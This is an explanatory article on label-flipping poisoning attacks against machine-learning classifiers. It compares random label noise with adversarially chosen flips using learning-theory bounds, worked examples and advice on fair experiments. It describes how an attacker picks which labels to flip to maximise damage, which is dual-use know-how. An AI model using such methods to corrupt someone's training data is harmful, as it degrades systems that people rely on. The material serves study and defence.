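# Random and adversarially chosen label flips: how much more damage chosen flips do, and why

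## What is being compared

Label flipping replaces correct labels in a training set with wrong ones. The training set is the list of examples from which a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, learns its rule. Each example has features, the numbers that describe the input (such as word counts for an email or pixel brightness for a photograph), and a label, which names its class. A flip changes only the label, so a flipped spam email contains the same words but is now labeled as legitimate mail.

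Annotators flip many labels by mistake, but attackers flip others deliberately. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, give the example of spam filters that retrain on their users' feedback, where an attacker with an account can report messages under the wrong class. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies label flipping as a poisoning attack, meaning an attack on the training stage. It uses the term "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade the whole model and not just its answers on a few chosen inputs. Accidental errors don't target particular inputs, so a comparison of random and chosen flips has to measure how much accuracy the whole model loses in each case.

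### Classifiers and their boundaries

A binary classifier assigns each input to one of two classes, usually written −1 and +1, and a multi-class classifier assigns it to one of three or more. Most binary classifiers compute a score $f(x)$ for an input $x$ and predict +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs at which the prediction changes form the decision boundary, which is a line or curve when there are two features. Flipped labels do damage by moving this boundary.

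Developers judge a classifier on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. Clean test accuracy is the share of test examples the classifier gets right when all the test labels are correct. If the test set also contained flipped labels, correct predictions on those examples would count as errors, and a low score could come from either a bad classifier or bad test labels.

A linear classifier gives each input $x$ the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so its decision boundary is straight. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns the score into a probability and is trained by finding the weights that make the training labels most probable.

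The support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin, the empty strip between the boundary and the nearest training examples on either side. Real data rarely leave such a strip empty, so the SVM allows violations at a price. It solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The first term is smaller when the margin is wider. The second, the hinge loss, is zero for an example on its correct side and outside the margin, and grows steadily as the example moves into the margin and across the boundary. The fitted boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. The regularization constant $C$ sets the penalty for violating the margin. According to scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, the guide to a widely used software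 library, a low $C$ gives a smooth boundary, while a high $C$ pushes the fit toward classifying every training example correctly. If some labels have been flipped, a high $C$ also pushes the fit toward matching those wrong labels, so the guide recommends a lower $C$ for noisy data.

An SVM can also draw curved boundaries if it compares inputs through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x - x'\rVert^2)$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger $\gamma$ shortens the distance over which a training example has an effect. To handle more than two classes, software combines binary SVMs, either one for each pair of classes (45 for ten classes) or one for each class against the rest.

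A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function, and its boundary can take complicated shapes. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The training loss for logistic regression and SVMs is convex (bowl-shaped), so an algorithm can find its lowest value. A network's loss is not convex, and where training ends up depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs on identical labels can therefore differ slightly in accuracy.

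### Random and adversarial flips

Random flips change the labels of examples drawn uniformly from the training set, regardless of their features or the model. If there are more than two classes, the scheme must also specify which wrong label each example gets. In the common symmetric scheme, as *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (2026) defines it, each label stays the same with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise changes to one of the other classes, all equally likely. The number of flips therefore varies from draw to draw. With 1,000 examples and $\eta$ at 10%, it averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9. The same paper also uses asymmetric flips, which move a label to an adjacent class in a fixed order. These flips aren't adversarial either, but they follow a pattern, as real labeling errors often do.

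A rule or an optimizer picks adversarial flips to raise the model's error on clean test data. The attacker can change only a limited number or share of the training labels, called the flip budget. Two simple rules need only a model trained on the clean labels. Nearest-first flips the examples closest to the decision boundary, and furthest-first flips those furthest from it. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012), which introduced the optimization method ALFA, likens nearest-first to a thoughtless labeler who gets the hard cases wrong and furthest-first to a malicious one who deliberately mislabels the easy cases.

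Choosing which labels to flip usually requires more knowledge than flipping them at random, which requires none. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the learning algorithm and the training data. This is generous to the attacker, but they explain that they want to find the largest loss an SVM can suffer. Comparing their chosen flips with random ones therefore also measures how much that knowledge adds to the damage.

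### The adversary's problem

Let $y$ be the correct training labels, $\tilde y$ the labels after flipping, $T$ a clean test set and $L$ the flip budget. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in T} \ell\bigl(y, f_{\tilde y}(x)\bigr) \quad\text{with at most } L \text{ labels of } \tilde y \text{ differing from } y,$$

where the learner, who sees only the flipped labels, responds with

$$f_{\tilde y} = \arg\min_{f}\ \Bigl[\Omega(f) + C\sum_i \ell\bigl(\tilde y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

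Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated rules, such as the $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ of the SVM. This is called a bilevel problem because one optimization problem sits inside the other. To score a candidate set of flips, the attacker must first train a model on the data with those flips. (Notation varies; in the 2012 paper, $C$ is the attacker's budget and $\gamma$ is the learner's regularization constant.) A real attacker may not have the test set, so Xiao, Biggio and colleagues use the training examples with their original labels instead.

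The harm from flipping one label can depend on which others are flipped, because each flip may move the boundary. Two flips that do little separately may do a lot together, and two strong ones may largely duplicate each other. An attacker who ranks the examples by how much harm each would do on its own and flips the top $L$ may therefore miss the worst set. The attacker would have to try every set to be certain of finding it.

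Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the most damaging 20 labels to flip out of 300 by checking every combination. There were more than $7 \times 10^{30}$, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. At a million training runs per second, the search would take over $10^{17}$ years, and 300 examples is not a large training set. With ten classes, each of the 20 flips can go to any of nine wrong labels, which multiplies the number of combinations by about $10^{19}$. A single flip among 300 binary labels takes only 300 training runs, and two flips take 44,850, but Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) call enumeration infeasible beyond one or two flips in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*.

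They also solved the problem exactly for small datasets. An SVM's training problem is convex, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly, and the two nested problems can be combined into one large integer program. Extremely wide neural networks train like SVMs with a particular kernel, so the method covers them too. It still takes exponential time in the worst case and can handle a few hundred labelled examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reduced the running time to polynomial under certain conditions, which is fast enough for standard image datasets, but its exact answer is for infinitely wide networks and covers one test prediction at a time.

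An attacker trying to lower accuracy must choose one set of flips to use against all the test examples. Sabanayagam and colleagues computed the worst case both for each prediction separately and for the whole test set. They studied graph neural networks (networks whose inputs are linked to one another) on a two-class version of Cora-ML, a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations. With 20% of the labels open to flipping, they could not certify any prediction as safe from an attack aimed at it alone, but more than 40% of the predictions were certain to survive any single attack on the whole test set. Adding up the worst cases for separate predictions therefore gives an upper limit on the loss of accuracy, and possibly a very loose one.

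For ordinary neural networks, even the inner problem is hard to solve exactly. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, describes methods that approximate training with a few steps of gradient descent and optimize through those steps. Practical attacks on larger problems are heuristics, so the harm they do is a lower bound on the harm that is possible. One such heuristic, ALFA, takes about three seconds on the 300 examples for which enumeration was infeasible.

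### Damage, damage gap and budget ratio

Damage is the drop in clean test accuracy, in percentage points, when a model is trained on flipped labels instead of the original ones. The damage gap is the damage from adversarial flips minus the damage from random flips at the same flip budget. The budget ratio is the number of random flips needed to cause a given amount of damage, divided by the number of adversarial flips needed to cause the same amount.

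The figures in this table are invented. Both classifiers have 1,000 training examples.

| Invented example | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without flips | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy after 100 random flips | 93% | 89% |
| Accuracy after 100 adversarial flips | 80% | 84% |
| Damage gap at 100 flips | 13 points | 5 points |
| Random flips that do as much damage as 100 adversarial ones | 300 | 400 |
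| Budget ratio | 3 | 4 |

Random flips do 2 points of damage to classifier A and adversarial flips do 15, a gap of 13 points. A is the worse case by that measure, but B is worse by the budget ratio, because 100 adversarial flips do as much damage as 400 random flips on B and only 300 on A.

These results are consistent. On a plot of damage against the number of flips, with one curve for each kind of flip, the damage gap is the vertical distance between the curves, and the budget ratio compares them horizontally. B loses accuracy very slowly under random flips, so its random curve is nearly flat and it takes many flips to reach even 5 points of damage. Someone who knows roughly what share of the labels an attacker could reach will want the gap, since it gives the accuracy at stake. The ratio is more useful for judging how far a test with random flips overstates the number of labels an attacker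 would need.

The gap is also hard to interpret without its flip budget, and the ratio without its level of damage, because both numbers change with where they are measured. The gap is zero at zero flips, and it closes again at large budgets if both kinds of flips reduce the model to guessing. In a balanced binary problem, flipping half the labels at random leaves nothing to learn, so if an attacker can reduce a model to guessing by flipping 10% of the labels, the ratio at that level of damage cannot be much above 5. If an experiment stops at 30% random flips before matching the adversarial damage, it gives only a lower bound on the ratio.

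### What a random-flip test leaves out

Tests described as attacks often use random flips. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Their "label flipping attack" chose up to 20% of the training images uniformly at random and gave each a random wrong label. With 20% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of logistic regression fell by 7.05 points, from 90.05% to 83.00%. A linear SVM lost 4.95 points, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost 0.75.

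This experiment is a useful measurement of what careless labelling does, but it doesn't show whether random forests withstand label flipping attacks. When wrong labels are scattered through the data, the correct labels around them outnumber them. An attacker with the same 1,600 flips could concentrate them in one region, where the wrong labels would be the majority, and the experiment doesn't show how the forest would do then. This omission is serious because the measured gap in damage between random and chosen flips is often large. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert warned in 2012 that it may be too optimistic to build learning methods on the assumption that label noise is random. They tried the ALFA attack on an SVM designed to tolerate random label noise, and the SVM held up against random flips but suffered badly under the attack.

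Conversely, a company worried only about tired annotators would overestimate its losses if it planned around figures for adversarial flips, because tired annotators don't choose their mistakes to do the most damage.

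## What theory predicts for unlimited data

With enough training data, random flips need not reduce accuracy at all, while adversarial flips can reduce it by up to two percentage points for every 1% of labels flipped. Both results assume a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the training labels. Real learners have limited data, and most minimize something other than the number of errors. The unlimited case is still useful because it separates the damage that more data would repair from the damage that would remain.

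### Random flips leave the best classifier unchanged

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the correct label of an input $x$ is +1. It can lie between 0 and 1, since two emails with the same features may belong to different classes. Suppose each label flips with probability $\eta$, whatever the input. A training label is then +1 if the correct label was +1 and didn't flip, or was −1 and did, so the probability of seeing +1 becomes

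$$\tilde p(x) = (1-\eta)\,p(x) + \eta\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr) = (1-2\eta)\,p(x) + \eta.$$

The best possible classifier predicts +1 wherever $p(x)$, the probability that the label is +1, is above one half. Randomly flipping each label with probability $\eta$ changes $p(x)$ to $\tilde p(x)$, where $\tilde p(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\bigl(p(x)-\tfrac12\bigr)$. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the two differences have the same sign, so the flips make the classes look more alike without moving the best boundary between them. With 20% flips, for example, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.38.

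A learner restricted to simple rules, such as straight lines, has the same protection if it counts errors. A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of the correct labels disagrees with the flipped labels at the rate

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,d,$$

so the rule with the fewest errors on correct labels also has the fewest on flipped ones. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, used this fact to prove that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements works at any rate of random flips below one half. Their example is a customs officer who learns to recognize smugglers from searches that sometimes give the wrong answer. Even if 40% of the searches did, the officer would arrive at the right rule after enough travelers.

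Symmetric flips among $k$ classes can be tolerated at even higher rates. The wrong labels are divided evenly among $k-1$ classes, so the correct label stays the most common one until $\eta$ reaches $(k-1)/k$, which is 90% for ten classes.

### The price in sample size

Random flips don't change the ranking of the rules, but they bring their error rates closer together. To reject a rule with true error $\varepsilon$ in favor of a perfect one, the learner must detect a difference of $(1-2\eta)\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Chance variation in an error rate measured on $n$ examples shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the number of examples must grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$.

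| Random flips | Remaining difference between rules | Factor on sample size | Clean examples worth as much as 10,000 flipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.56 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.78 | 3,600 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 | 400 |

*Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries* (Aslam and Decatur, 1994) derives a formula for recovering a statistic of the clean data from noisy labels. The formula divides by $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the share of labels flipped. In the simplest case, if a share $q$ of the noisy labels is +1, the clean share is $(q-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$. At 40% flips, a one-point error in $q$ becomes a five-point error in the estimated clean share, and reducing the error fivefold takes 25 times the data.

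The factor understates the cost of the first few flips when some rule fits the clean data perfectly. A learner who knows that every label is correct can discard a rule after a single mistake. For 1,000 candidate rules, Angluin and Laird's account of the clean case gives about 200 examples as enough for an error below 5% with 95% confidence. A single wrong label can ruin that strategy. If the learner compares error rates instead, the standard bound on chance variation asks for

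$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of rules and $\delta$ the accepted risk of failure. At 10% flips this comes to about 13,000. The bound is loose, and Angluin and Laird mention a later improvement by Laird that grows with $1/\varepsilon$ and not $1/\varepsilon^2$.

For such a learner, the damage from random flips in an experiment therefore comes from a shortage of data, and it should shrink as the training set grows. There is no reason to expect the damage from adversarial flips to shrink too if the attacker's share of the labels stays the same.

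### How flips win a local majority

The protection against random flips depends on the flip rate being below one half at every input, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that both belong to the positive class. Input $a$ makes up 10% of the data and 60% of its labels flip, while $b$ makes up 90% and 48% of its labels flip. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the training labels, which is the average flip rate, but a rule that wrongly puts $a$ in the negative class disagrees with only 47.2%.

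Careless labeling can have a similar effect if it mislabels one class more often than the other. If annotators miss 40% of spam and never mislabel legitimate mail, $\tilde p(x)$ equals $0.6\,p(x)$, and the best fit to the training labels predicts spam only where the true probability of spam is above 83%. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* notes that the standard nearest-neighbor vote, which predicts the most common label among nearby training examples, does not converge to the best classifier under such noise, however much data it has.

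An attacker can reverse the prediction at an input by deliberately making the wrong label the majority there. If $p(x)$ is above one half, this requires flipping slightly more than a share $p(x)-\tfrac12$ of the labels at that input. Accuracy there then falls from $p(x)$ to $1-p(x)$, a loss of $2\bigl(p(x)-\tfrac12\bigr)$. Each flip therefore removes up to two correct predictions, whether the labels at that input were certain or nearly evenly split. Across the whole dataset, flipping a share $\eta$ of the labels can lower accuracy by up to $2\eta$.

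### A threshold on a line

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 above it. The learner predicts −1 below a threshold and +1 above it, and chooses the threshold with the fewest training errors. The flip budget is 10%.

After random flips, a threshold $t$ has a training error of $0.1 + 0.8\,|t-0.5|$. This is lowest at $t = 0.5$, so the learner finds the correct threshold and the damage is zero.

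If an attacker flips the label of every input between 0.5 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 fits the new labels perfectly, so the learner chooses it and misclassifies 10% of clean test inputs. The training error is zero, lower than after random flips, so a developer who looked only at that would think the data were clean.

The attacker can do better by leaving those labels alone and flipping the ones between 0.6 and 0.7. The correct threshold then makes 10% training errors, all on flipped labels. A threshold of 0.7 also makes 10%, all on the unflipped labels between 0.5 and 0.6, and a learner that picks it has a test error of 20%. To break the tie, the attacker can instead flip the labels between 0.599 and 0.699. A threshold of 0.699 then makes only 9.9% training errors, so the learner picks it, and the damage is 19.9 points. The same number of flips between 0.9 and 1 would have done no damage,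 because to fit them the learner would have to misclassify everything between 0.5 and 0.9.

Flipping 10% of the labels can lower accuracy by at most 20 points, however the flips are chosen. The correct rule disagrees with at most 10% of the training labels, and the rule the learner picks disagrees with no more than that. Two rules that each differ from the same labels on at most 10% of inputs differ from each other on at most 20%. The argument also works if a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is flipped and the best available rule has clean error $r$. That rule's training error is at most $r+\eta$, so the learned rule's clean error is at most $r+2\eta$. If a model trained on plentiful data loses more than twice its flip budget, the cause must be something other than error counting.

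In this example, random flips do no damage until they reach 50%, while an attacker needs a budget of only $D/2$ to do damage $D$. The budget ratio is therefore about $1/D$, which is 5 for 20 points of damage and 50 for 2 points. A learner that handles random flips well should have a very large ratio at low levels of damage.

Choosing from fewer rules can protect the learner. In *Learning in the Limit with Adversarial Disturbances*, Caramanis and Mannor consider inputs spread evenly from −5 to 5 and only two candidate thresholds, 0 and 1, with 10% of the inputs between them. An attacker who can flip less than 5% of the labels can do no harm, because the correct threshold always has fewer training errors. At 5%, the attacker can flip half the labels between 0 and 1, making the two thresholds fit equally well.

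### Ten classes

The same arithmetic applies to a problem with ten equally common classes that a model can separate perfectly on clean data. Suppose the learner predicts the most common label around each input. Each class makes up 10% of the data, so relabeling 51% of one class uses 5.1% of all the labels. A 10% budget is therefore enough to make the learner misclassify one whole class and 96% of another.

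The attacker spreads the flips evenly within those inputs and gives all the flips in a class the same wrong label. For example, 51% of the handwritten threes carry the label "8", so the learner classifies every three as an eight. The damage is 19.6 points, and it approaches 20 as the flipped share falls toward one half.

The attacker needs fewer flips when they all go to one wrong class. If the attacker divided them evenly among the nine wrong classes, the correct label would remain the most common until 90% of the labels in the targeted class had flipped.

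Random flips with the same 10% budget leave 90% of each class's labels correct and change about 1.1% to each wrong class. The correct label keeps its majority in every class by a wide margin, so random flips do no damage, and the gap between chosen and random flips is almost 20 points.

### Worst cases in learning theory

These examples match general results about probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner must have a high probability of finding a rule with low error, for any true rule in a known class and any distribution of inputs. The limits below therefore describe the worst case over rules and distributions, and a particular dataset may be much safer.

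Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary who can replace both the features and the labels of a randomly selected share $\eta$ of the examples. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is 11.1% when $\eta$ is 10%. A simplified version of their proof uses two rules that disagree on one input, which has probability $\varepsilon$. Correct examples of that input make up a share $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ of the data, and the adversary uses its whole share $\eta$ for copies with the opposite label. The two shares are equal when $\varepsilon = \eta/(1-\eta)$, and the training data then look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess.

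Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, let the adversary see the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. They proved that no algorithm can achieve an error below $2\eta$ for any non-trivial class of rules, and that a learner can achieve any error above $2\eta$ with a reasonable number of examples if the class is not too rich. Their adversary can also change features, but Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, gives the same $2\eta$ for an adversary who can change only labels, as in the threshold example.

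Xiao and colleagues misstate one of these results in the introduction to their 2015 paper on support vector machines. They give $\eta/(1-\eta)$ as a lower bound on the test error under stochastic label noise and $2\eta$ as the bound under adversarial noise. The first bound is Kearns and Li's, and it applies to malicious errors. Kearns and Li contrast these with random label noise, which learners can tolerate at any rate below one half. (They do prove a similar limit for random noise, but only for learners that see only examples labeled positive.) At a 10% noise rate, the misstated bounds give 11 and 20 points of error, a gap of 9, while the correct figures for unlimited data are 0 and 20.

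The $2\eta$ bound assumes a deterministic rule, one that always gives the same answer to the same input. A learner that cannot tell two rules apart can hedge by answering at random where they disagree, which halves its worst error. Blanc worked out the best possible guarantees for such randomized rules:

| Who picks the corrupted examples | What can change | Best guarantee, deterministic rule | Best guarantee, randomized rule | The two at a rate of 10% |
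|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Labels, at random | 0 | 0 | 0% and 0% |
| Chance | Anything, by an adversary | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\tfrac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| An adversary | Labels only | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ | 20% and 10% |
| An adversary | Anything | $2\eta$ | $\tfrac32\,\eta$ | 20% and 15% |

Blanc also notes that the deterministic bound depends on a "heavy" input, one that appears many times in the data. Without heavy inputs, a deterministic rule can do about as well as a randomized one by splitting the disputed region. In the threshold example, a learner that can't tell whether the true threshold is 0.5 or 0.7 could choose 0.6 and be wrong on 10% of inputs in either case. The 20-point loss in that example comes from choosing the threshold with the fewest training errors.

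Hedging may require a rule from outside the original class. Caramanis and Mannor divide a disk into equal wedges, and each candidate rule labels as positive a run of neighboring wedges that covers a share $\eta$ of the area. The attacker flips every positive label, leaving only negatives. A learner that picks a candidate at random has an expected error of $2\eta(1-\eta)$, or 18% if the attacker can flip 10% of the labels. Predicting "negative" everywhere would be wrong on only 10%, but that rule isn't one of the candidates.

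An adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt can gain far more than a factor of two if the learner has to be fast. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that this advantage has no upper limit. For any ratio, say 100, there is a learning problem that a fast algorithm can solve at some corruption rate when chance picks the examples that the adversary may corrupt. If the adversary picks them, no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy at a hundredth of that rate. The researchers constructed these problems for the proof, and both adversaries may change features as well as labels, so the result doesn't predict a ratio for ordinary classifiers.

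### Convex losses lose the protection

Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, even for simple rules of the form "all of these features are present". Support vector machines and logistic regression avoid this problem by minimizing a convex loss, but the guarantee against random flips no longer holds for them.

Let $m = y f(x)$ be the score in the direction of the correct label, which is positive if the prediction is right. With random flips, the average loss on an example is $(1-\eta)\,\ell(m) + \eta\,\ell(-m)$. If $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is the same for every $m$, this equals $(1-2\eta)\,\ell(m)$ plus a constant, so the ranking of rules does not change. Counting errors meets this condition because exactly one of $m$ and $-m$ is an error. The hinge loss does not meet it. An example with a score of 50 has a loss of 0 under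 its correct label and 51 under the wrong one, so flipped labels add large losses to confident correct predictions.

Long and Servedio proved in 2008, as *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) restates their theorem, that there is a problem on which a linear classifier trained with any loss from a broad convex family does no better than guessing after random flips. The family includes the losses behind the linear SVM and logistic regression. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) adds that the classes in this problem are perfectly separable and that any nonzero rate of flips is enough.

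In a small example of the same kind, the positive points lie at three locations, and the negative points lie at the mirror images of those locations on the other side of the origin. The SVM has no penalty on its weights, and the data are unlimited.

| Location of positive inputs | Share of the class | Score with $w=(50,\,0)$ | Score with $w=(1,\,9.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 50 | 1 |
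| (0.02, 0.1) | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| (0.02, −0.02) | 50% | 1 | −0.18 |

On clean labels, the weights (50, 0) classify everything correctly with zero hinge loss. After 10% of the labels are flipped at random, their average loss is 1.43, almost all of it from flipped labels at (1, 0). The weights (1, 9.8) have an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible, so the SVM learns them and gets half of the test inputs wrong. Collecting more data would not help. A learner that minimized the number of training errors would have kept (50, 0), which disagrees with 10% of the training labels, compared with 50% for (1, 9.8).

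Adversarial flips are still more efficient in this example. Random flips cause the collapse once they pass about 4.4% of the labels, while an attacker who flips only labels at (1, 0) and its mirror image needs about 1.2%, between a quarter and a third as many. Both do 50 points of damage, whereas flipping 1.2% of the labels could do at most 2.4 points of damage to a learner that counts errors. The most harmful labels to flip here are far from the boundary, where flips did nothing in the threshold example.

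Theoretical guarantees are weaker for fast algorithms that learn linear classifiers in general. According to *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, earlier efficient methods could guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$ only if the rate of malicious errors, $\eta$, was at most on the order of $\varepsilon\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin between the classes. Equivalently, the guaranteed error is on the order of $\eta/\gamma$, which is much larger than $2\eta$ when the margin is narrow.

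Long and Servedio's theorem shows that bad problems exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, and it doesn't apply to every convex method. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects citations of the theorem, some of which overstate it by describing convex methods as inherently unsuited to random label noise. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* shows that the linear loss, $1-m$, is immune to symmetric flips for any class of rules, and that it is essentially the only convex loss with this property. The hinge loss is the same as the linear loss inside the margin, so an SVM with a very low $C$, whose scores all stay small, is immune too. In the example above, such an SVM classifies every input correctly with or without random flips. Ordinary least squares is also safe for a linear classifier, because random flips multiply the average label at every input by $1-2\eta$,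 which shrinks the fitted scores without changing their signs.

### Models that fit every training label

The error-counting guarantees don't cover models flexible enough to reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones, because their training error is always zero. How much random flips hurt such a model depends on how far the effect of a single label extends.

The simplest case is the one-nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. If the input determines the correct label and the data are unlimited, the closest example almost always belongs to the right class, but its label has been flipped with probability $\eta$. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels therefore lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, and more data doesn't reduce that drop.

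An attacker can do more damage by flipping the examples that are the nearest neighbors of the most inputs. For inputs spread evenly along a line, the gaps between training examples vary by chance, and the 10% of examples with the most space around them are the nearest neighbors of about 25% of all inputs. Flipping those examples lowers accuracy by 25 points, which gives a damage gap of 15 points and again exceeds $2\eta$.

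However, fitting every label need not be harmful. A majority vote among many neighbors can be altered only at the exact training inputs, where it returns their own labels instead. If the inputs vary continuously, a new one almost never coincides with a training input, so the altered rule has the same test accuracy as the plain vote. With unlimited data and a suitably growing number of voters, random flips at a rate below one half then do no damage, while an attacker can still change the majority in some neighborhoods and lower test accuracy by up to $2\eta$. Because the altered rule also has zero training error, knowing that a neural network has memorized its training set isn't enough to determine how much damage random flips will do.

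## How to run a fair comparison

Theory gives the damage gap only for idealized learners, so finding it for a particular classifier and dataset requires an experiment. The basic experiment is to train one model on the correct labels, one on randomly flipped labels and one on adversarially flipped labels, then compare their accuracy on the same clean test set. The result depends heavily on details such as how the experimenter draws the random flips and whether the learner's settings stay fixed.

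### The flip budget

A budget of 10% can mean 10% of all labels or 10% of the labels in one class. If 200 of 1,000 emails are spam, the first allows 100 flips and the second, applied to spam, allows 20. The share of all labels is the better default, because random flips fall in every class. But an attack confined to a few classes can run out of labels to flip. *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) describes two attacks on graph neural networks (GNNs) that flip labels only between the two most common classes. In the usual test on the Cora-ML citation data, those classes hold at most 20% of the training labels, so neither attack can use a 30% budget. At 20%, both attacks must flip every label in the two classes, and they produce identical flips.

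Some attackers add mislabeled examples instead of replacing labels. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider this more realistic, since replacing labels requires access to the developer's database. Their 3% budget means three added examples for every 100 clean ones. A mislabeled copy of a clean example is weaker than a flip because it adds a wrong label without removing the correct one. For a learner that counts errors, it takes 20% added copies to match 10% flips, so comparing 10% chosen copies with 10% random flips understates the gap in damage between chosen and random flips.

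The damage can also depend on the size of the training set. Lu and colleagues found that two earlier attacks, which also change features, did less damage as the training set grew, with the budget fixed at 3%. Results from a few hundred examples may therefore not carry over to the full dataset, even at the same percentage.

Random and adversarial flips need the same schedule. Most attackers choose their flips once, before training. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the attacker choose again in every epoch (pass through the training data), and they gave random flips the same schedule. When a new random 5% of labels is flipped in each of their 200 epochs, nearly every example has a wrong label at some point. But each example usually appears with its correct label, so a network can't simply memorize the wrong one, as it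 can when the flips are fixed.

In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's setup, the attacker controls a share $k$ of the examples and may flip the labels of a share $b$ of those, so the overall budget is $kb$. The damage from random flips depends only on this product, because a random choice from a random subset is still random. The damage from adversarial flips also depends on how many examples the attacker can choose from. With $k$ at 5% and $b$ at 100%, the attacker must flip every label they control to use the full budget, while with $k$ at 100% and $b$ at 5% they can pick the most damaging 5% of the whole dataset. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that wider access was often more damaging at the same $kb$, so a damage gap reported for $kb$ alone is hard to interpret.

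### The random flips

A single random draw of flips can do unusually little or unusually great damage, so an experiment needs several draws. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert averaged their results over 60 repetitions. In tests on two-dimensional data, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues instead drew 10 random sets of 20 flips from 200 training examples and kept the most damaging set. If damage is normally distributed across draws, the worst of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose random flips do 3 points of damage on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and adversarial flips do 12. The worst of 10 random draws would then do about 6 points of damage, narrowing the gap from 9 points to about 6.

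The mean over random draws is the right baseline for estimating how much damage careless labeling does. Keeping the worst of many draws is itself a crude attack, so the worst draw is a useful comparison for adversarial methods. If a method trains 1,000 models to choose its flips, comparing it with the worst of 1,000 random draws shows how much of the damage comes from the method and how much from the number of attempts. It's best to report both the mean and the worst draw, and to label each.

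Adversarial flips often come mostly from one class. With 500 examples in each of two classes, flipping 100 positive labels leaves 400 positives and 600 negatives, while 100 random flips leave the classes about equal. This imbalance can move the boundary no matter which positives the attacker picks. To measure this effect, the experimenter can add a second baseline that flips as many labels in each class as the attack does, but chooses the examples at random within each class. The damage gap is still measured against uniform random flips, and the second baseline shows how much of that gap comes from class balance.

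With more than two classes, it also matters which wrong label each example gets. As in the earlier ten-class example, flips do more harm when they all go to one wrong class. Lingam and colleagues similarly found, using an approximate formula for accuracy, that random flips hurt the best possible classifier most when each class has only one wrong label to flip to. An attack that chooses both the example and its wrong label therefore has two advantages over symmetric random flips.

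Their results on CoraFull, a citation dataset with 70 classes, help separate the two. All the optimized flips in this table come from the same kind of attack, which picks the best examples for a given set of wrong labels.

| How the examples and wrong labels were chosen | Accuracy at 10% flips | Accuracy at 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples, random wrong class | 55.2% | 51.3% |
| Optimized examples, random wrong class | 54.5% | 40.9% |
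| Optimized examples, most likely wrong class | 51.3% | 33.3% |
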